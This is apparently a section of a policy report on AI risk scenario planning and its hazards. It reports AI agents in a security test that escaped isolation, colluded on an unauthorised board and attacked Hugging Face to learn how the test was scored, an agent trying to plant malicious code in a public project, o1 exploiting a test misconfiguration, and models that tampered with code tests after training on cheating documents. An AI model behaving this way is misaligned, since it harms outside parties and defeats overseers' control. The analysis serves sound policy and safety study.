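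OpenAI had also published a small example. In September 2024, while it was testing its o1 model on a computer-security puzzle, the puzzle failed to start, and the model used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer. The model stayed within the test and did no damage, but OpenAI remarked that the behaviour showed elements of seeking resources and power to reach a goal.

METR's investigation of the July attack suggests that something similar happened on a much larger scale. About 700 of some 1,200 agents taking part in a security test joined in, and they seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. This was less expected, though Hammond and colleagues had warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of AI systems could collude.

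*AI 2027* matches the real attack less closely than it first appears to. It describes a model that could break into servers and copy itself, and places it in January 2027, about six months after the real attack. But it describes what such a model would be able to do if it escaped, and includes no scene in which hundreds of agents attack another company to do better on a test.

Preparation lagged behind these warnings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research subjects, without the formal thresholds the company applied to cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Britain's AI Security Institute published interviews with 25 experts in May 2026 and concluded that human oversight of AI rested on foundations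 "likely to erode". The British science department's register also covered loss of control. American agencies did not issue practices for responding to such incidents until October.

METR's report and the dates in OpenAI's report point to two gaps. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a company's human security testers had broken into another firm, the company would hope to find out before the victim disclosed it publicly.

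A second incident was handled better. Eurasia Review reports that the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests on 28 July, then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human volunteer rejected it. The institute's staff had reason to watch the traffic because they had deliberately allowed internet access, and they had had nearly two weeks to read about the Hugging Face incident. The two cases differ too much to show that the institute was better prepared in general, but they suggest that existing tools made close monitoring possible.

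Hindsight makes the earlier warnings look more precise. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people the outcomes of little-known historical events, and they then judged those outcomes to have been more likely all along. None of the works described here named the target, the year or the number of agents. A fair test would collect every equally specific warning about AI published by, say, the end of 2024 and count how many have come true. Kokotajlo's prediction of a wave of AI propaganda would count as a miss.

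Even with that allowance, the scenario was hardly unexamined, since researchers had described the mechanism for years and the developer had seen a mild case. The neglected part was the response, including who would notice that agents had left a test and who would call the victim. Those preparations would have taken little effort, and a planner could have seen their value without foreseeing this particular attack.

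### Scenarios with thin plans

Loss of control has attracted more attention since July. Public documents still show little planning for other plausible scenarios, though secret plans may exist for some of them.

A president or a company head might seize power by using AI systems to replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal would normally stop a coup. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include "global tyranny" under a single actor among their scenarios, and recommend safeguards against a faction taking control of a company, a country or the world. These aims are sensible, but the report does not say who should be responsible for them or what should trigger action. The closest entry on Britain's risk register is a new one on interference in democracy, but the measures announced alongside it concern company donations and money from overseas, and would do little about someone already in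 office.

This scenario is neglected because emergency plans usually give more power to the head of the government, who in this case may be the threat. Ministries are therefore badly placed to write the plan, and legislatures, courts and the armed forces' legal advisers are better suited to it. They could decide in advance, for example, whether a military AI system must refuse an unlawful order, and who checks that it does.

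*Sudden mass job loss.* The British government added job displacement to its AI scenarios in 2026, but its emergency planning does not yet reflect this. The societal risks in the 2025 register are public disorder, strikes and the return of British nationals from overseas. In the economy section of the Chronic Risks Analysis, the only risk about workers is a shortage of skills. If AI removed many jobs at once, a country could instead have more skilled workers than jobs for them.

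Governments have improvised support for workers before, which a sceptic could cite as a reason not to plan ahead. Britain announced its COVID-19 furlough scheme on 20 March 2020, opened it for claims a month later and eventually supported more than 11 million jobs. Spending on unemployment benefits also rises automatically when people lose work. But furlough paid employers to keep jobs that would return after the pandemic, and jobs lost to AI might not return. A finance ministry could usefully calculate what its existing benefits would cost if, say, a tenth of office workers lost their jobs in a year, and how soon the computer systems that pay those benefits would fall behind.

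*A government takeover of AI laboratories.* In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis argued that the United States would probably extend its control over AI companies gradually, through contracts, oversight and security rules, without buying them outright. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and nobody knows how the court would apply that ruling to a more abrupt takeover of an AI company.

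The gap in planning is easiest to see outside the United States. Take-Off, the British scenario in which America's leading AI companies join forces with their government, includes no British response. In April 2026, four British MPs from different parties complained that the National Risk Register did not address foreign governments using legal powers over technology companies to cut off or interfere with services. They were concerned about digital services in general, but a hospital that relied on an American AI model would have the same problem if the US government restricted the model's use overseas. The register's guide, published three months after the complaint, describes no new entry for this risk.

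AI companies have little reason to raise with customers the possibility that Washington might cut off foreign access to their models, and allied governments may not want to suggest it in public. A health ministry could start planning without offending anyone by listing the services that depend on a foreign model and checking what each contract provides for if the supplier's government orders it to end access.

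## Harms that planning ahead of public debate can do

A ministry that plans early for a neglected scenario may prevent a disaster, but it can also do harm. Critics say that scenarios can bring about the events they describe, that attackers can learn from them, that repeated alarms make people stop listening, and that plans made in private tend to serve the people who write them.

### Scenarios that bring about what they describe

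Moore's law is the clearest case of a forecast that helped make itself true, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He changed the period to two years in 1975. Sarma and colleagues explain how his observation became a shared plan. In 1994 the American chip makers' trade association used it as the baseline for a technology road map, so companies, suppliers and investors could plan around the same dates. A company that fell behind that schedule would lose business to competitors that kept up.

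But expectations alone were not enough. Chip makers also expected processors to keep getting faster, and Intel hoped to reach 10 gigahertz, but overheating stopped the rise at just under 4 gigahertz in about 2004. Forecasts of AGI may likewise attract money and talent without bringing AGI much closer, if it depends on a discovery nobody has made.

Forecasts can also change what rivals expect of each other. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a model for a month of safety tests. A company that delays gains £50 million if its rival delays too, because both avoid accidents, but loses £100 million in sales if its rival does not. Delaying is then worthwhile only if the company thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to delay. If both companies put that chance at 70 per cent, both will run the tests. A widely read story about a reckless race could lower both estimates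 to 60 per cent without any change in the technology, and both companies would then skip the tests.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The forecast was only one reason for the American build-up, but it made a race look more urgent than it was.

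Some people have used short AI timelines to argue for racing. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Five months later a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Nobody has shown that the essay caused the recommendation, and a commission set up to study rivalry with China might have made it anyway.

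Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that *AI 2027* makes the case against racing, since the race in it ends with humanity dead. But they cannot control which part readers remember. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He may well have held that view before he read the scenario.

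Ordinary competition explains much of the racing, because a rival's better product puts pressure on a company with or without scenarios about 2027. In February, one issue of Axios' newsletter *AI+* (2026) led with an article on how science fiction was shaping the AI industry, and also reported that Anthropic, to stay competitive, had weakened its pledge to pause. The charge that scenarios have made this race faster is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

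Staying silent would also have effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts of AI progress can reduce investment or make people complacent. They also think shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation, as Moore's law helped chip makers coordinate. But forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles and have similar incentives, so they may all coordinate on the same mistake.

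Planners can reduce the risk of encouraging a race by giving evidence for any claim that a competitor is ahead, including a scenario in which the competitor is slow or cautious, and describing ways for each side to check what the other is doing. In the example of the two companies, an inspection that raised both estimates from 60 to 80 per cent would make both willing to delay.

AI scenarios may also influence AI systems, because developers train their models on public text. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by training some models on invented documents claiming that the company's models cheat to get high scores, and others on documents claiming that they do not. The first group became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tampered with the tests checking their code. Further training of the sort companies normally use removed the worst of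 this behaviour. The experiment used a high concentration of documents about one habit, so it does not show that a few published scenarios would have any noticeable effect. If they did, developers could leave them out of the training data.

### Scenarios that teach attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A scenario can give an attacker a method, such as the steps for getting past a particular safeguard. It can also draw attention to an opportunity. An attacker who has never considered water companies as targets may do so after reading a vivid story about one.

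There is good evidence that warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. After the fall of Kabul in 2001, a journalist obtained a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained a 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small programme to develop them. It never carried out a mass attack with them, so the warnings gave the group the idea without the skill to act on it.

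A method is hard to keep secret once many people have a legitimate use for it. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions and leave out the methods. A few months later the board reversed its advice, partly because officials had found no workable way to share the details only with the scientists who needed them. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

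Scenario writers can often avoid the problem by leaving out the method, which officials do not need. Mengesha and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents sort failures by cause and harm rather than by remedy, which is where their own approach starts. A government can plan to shut down the model on rented computers, for example, without knowing which software flaw let it escape. A public scenario could therefore describe a water company that loses control of its pumps for two days, and include the question of how many engineers could run them by hand. The name of the vulnerable controller can stay in a restricted annex for the company and the cyber agency.

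More than 100 companies took roughly this approach in an open letter in August 2026. According to an Axios report relayed in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants as likely victims and urged them to strengthen their defences. Skilled attackers probably learned nothing new from the letter, since criminals have attacked hospitals for years. Some signatories sell computing and security services, so they also had a commercial reason to issue the warning.

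A list of response needs can be dangerous too. If a ministry publishes that it has no engineer on call at weekends, an attacker will strike at a weekend. Security researchers handle a similar problem by giving a company a deadline to fix a software flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. A ministry could likewise keep a gap secret until it has hired the engineers. This works less well for a danger with no known fix, such as a method for making a pathogen, because the method would be just as dangerous after 90 days.

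### False alarms

If planners keep warning about disasters that do not happen, people may stop listening before a real one occurs. Meteorologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and American tornado warnings are a good place to study it because about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms increase deaths. Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings, so forecasters could not save lives just by warning more readily. But casualty figures do not show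 whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the study did not account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to report having protected themselves. But a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict how common its residents thought they were, so the interviews do not explain how the false alarms changed their behaviour. Only 11 per cent of the households responded, and 31 per cent of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 per cent of those counties' population.

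Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different result in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About 87 per cent of the tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39 per cent on average. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 58 per cent expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 per cent expected to second-guess it. Most felt more relieved than angry. It is easy to promise in a survey to take shelter next time, and some people who do so will not follow through.

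Other research has also produced mixed results. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) cite one study in which false alarms had no effect on people's intention to shelter and another in which they reduced trust in the weather service. In simulator experiments on car warning systems, reviewed in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some drivers obeyed warnings less often when false alarms were common, while others obeyed about as often as before. False alarms probably do some damage, but people tolerate far more of them than the fable suggests.

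Tornado warnings are only a limited guide to how people will respond to AI warnings. People in Alabama know that tornadoes exist, and about one warning in four is followed by one, whereas no AI catastrophe has ever confirmed a warning. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite the episode as an example of crying wolf. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, the technology chief of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched". This shows that a specialist may discount an AI warning even two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, though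 it does not show that the public has stopped listening.

Failing to warn can damage trust more than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares the 1976 evacuation around the volcano La Soufrière, which experts later judged justified although the feared eruption never came, with the lasting criticism that followed missed eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. It recommends presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead of a prediction, as fire-danger ratings do. Few people call a "high" rating false when a dry forest goes all summer without burning.

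Planners can do the same by giving a probability and explaining it. If the chance of a serious AI incident is 20 per cent a year, there is a 51 per cent chance of three quiet years in a row, and a planner who said so in advance has nothing to retract. An official who says that disaster will strike by next autumn will probably look foolish. The reasons for a warning also matter. In the telephone interviews, people who thought of a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true reported slightly fewer false alarms than people who thought of it as a warning without good cause.

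### Plans that serve the planners

AI companies have begun preparing for the political consequences of a disaster as well as the disaster itself. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

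Much of the planning concerned the law. The companies knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the legislation that American leaders would turn to after a catastrophe. They mainly hurried to educate members of Congress. They assumed that the Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, then run into three obstacles: many legislators' poor grasp of the technology, an economy that depended on investment in AI, and open models that anyone could already download.

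OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios to help the company prepare, and a spokesperson said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi relied largely on unnamed insiders, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the planning is meant to stop an attack and how much is meant to survive the backlash. She also reports that many companies do scenario planning, and a company that refused to rehearse a disaster would deserve more criticism than one that rehearsed it.

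When an attack creates an opportunity to pass new legislation, the company whose model was responsible for the attack may be the only one with a finished bill. That bill could combine good technical rules with a limit on what the company must pay the victims. Legislators who had learned about AI mainly from the company might not notice what the bill left out.

Industries have obtained such protection before. In 1957 the United States capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after a reactor accident, because manufacturers and insurers would not accept unlimited liability. The law also guaranteed money for victims, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 insurers quickly paid evacuated families' living expenses. Congress had openly debated this arrangement, which served both the companies and the public, before anyone needed it. A similar cap for AI companies might be defensible,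 but legislators should consider it before a disaster, when they have time to ask what the public gets in return.

AI companies also argue in public. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), their leaders were sending Washington competing blueprints for superintelligence and disagreed about whether spreading powerful AI or containing it would make people safer. This rivalry gives legislators some protection, because each company has a reason to point out the flaws in another's plan. It helps much less where the companies share interests, as they probably do on liability.

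Legislators could ask AI companies what laws they have drafted to propose after a disaster, and publish the answers. Victims' groups, small businesses and independent researchers would then have time to write their own versions. Governments deserve the same suspicion, because a security ministry that plans in private may give itself more power than it needs. Emergency powers therefore need limits set in advance.

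### Secret, expert-only and public planning

Planners can reduce some of these harms by choosing carefully who sees a plan.

| Who sees the plan | Speed | Legitimacy | Correction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the officials or executives who write it | Quick to write and change, but others must learn it during the emergency | Weak, because people who would bear the costs have no say | Weak, because a small group checks its own work |
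| Invited experts as well | Weeks or months | Depends on who chose the experts and who paid them | Good for technical mistakes, poor for assumptions that all the experts share |
| Everyone | Slowest, and opponents may block it | Strongest, if the planners respond to what they hear | Widest range of critics, though attackers can read it too |

Planning in secret saves time at first but can cause delays later. When British ministers kept the lessons of the 2016 influenza exercise from local councils, the councils could not act on them. Expert review catches more mistakes, but governments do not always use it. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which tested all 23 of the country's response capabilities, was the first that the government had asked a team of critics to challenge.

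Public planning can fail because it attracts attention too early. In 2009 a bill in Congress would have let Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pay doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients who wanted to plan ahead. Opponents said it would create "death panels". Congress dropped the idea, and Medicare did not start paying for these conversations until 2016. An AI plan could also be dropped if a ministry published a rough draft that opponents could easily misrepresent. Experts can help remove confusing passages before publication, but they cannot consent to a plan on behalf of everyone else.

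A government should put a scenario to the public before it adopts any plan that would restrict people's freedom, make them pay or require them to do something. For the AI model running on rented computers, the public should know who can order a shutdown, how long the order lasts and who compensates a hospital that loses its service. People will object to some of the answers, and it is much better to hear the objections before an emergency. The case for publishing is also strong when the planners would gain from the plan, or when the people who could spot its mistakes, such as nurses and network engineers, are not helping to write it.

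Even then, the ministry should keep some details secret, such as unrepaired weaknesses and the exact level of activity that sets off an alarm, since a criminal or an AI agent that knew the level could stay just below it. A committee of legislators with security clearance could read the secret passages and judge whether each would help an attacker. Those that would should stay secret until the ministry has fixed the weakness, but the committee should insist on publishing any that would only embarrass the ministry.

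Officials can also wait to publish a plan while it is only a few pages of questions that commit nobody to anything. Once they ask for money, legal powers or a company's cooperation, they have started to make choices for other people, and they should make the scenario behind those choices public.
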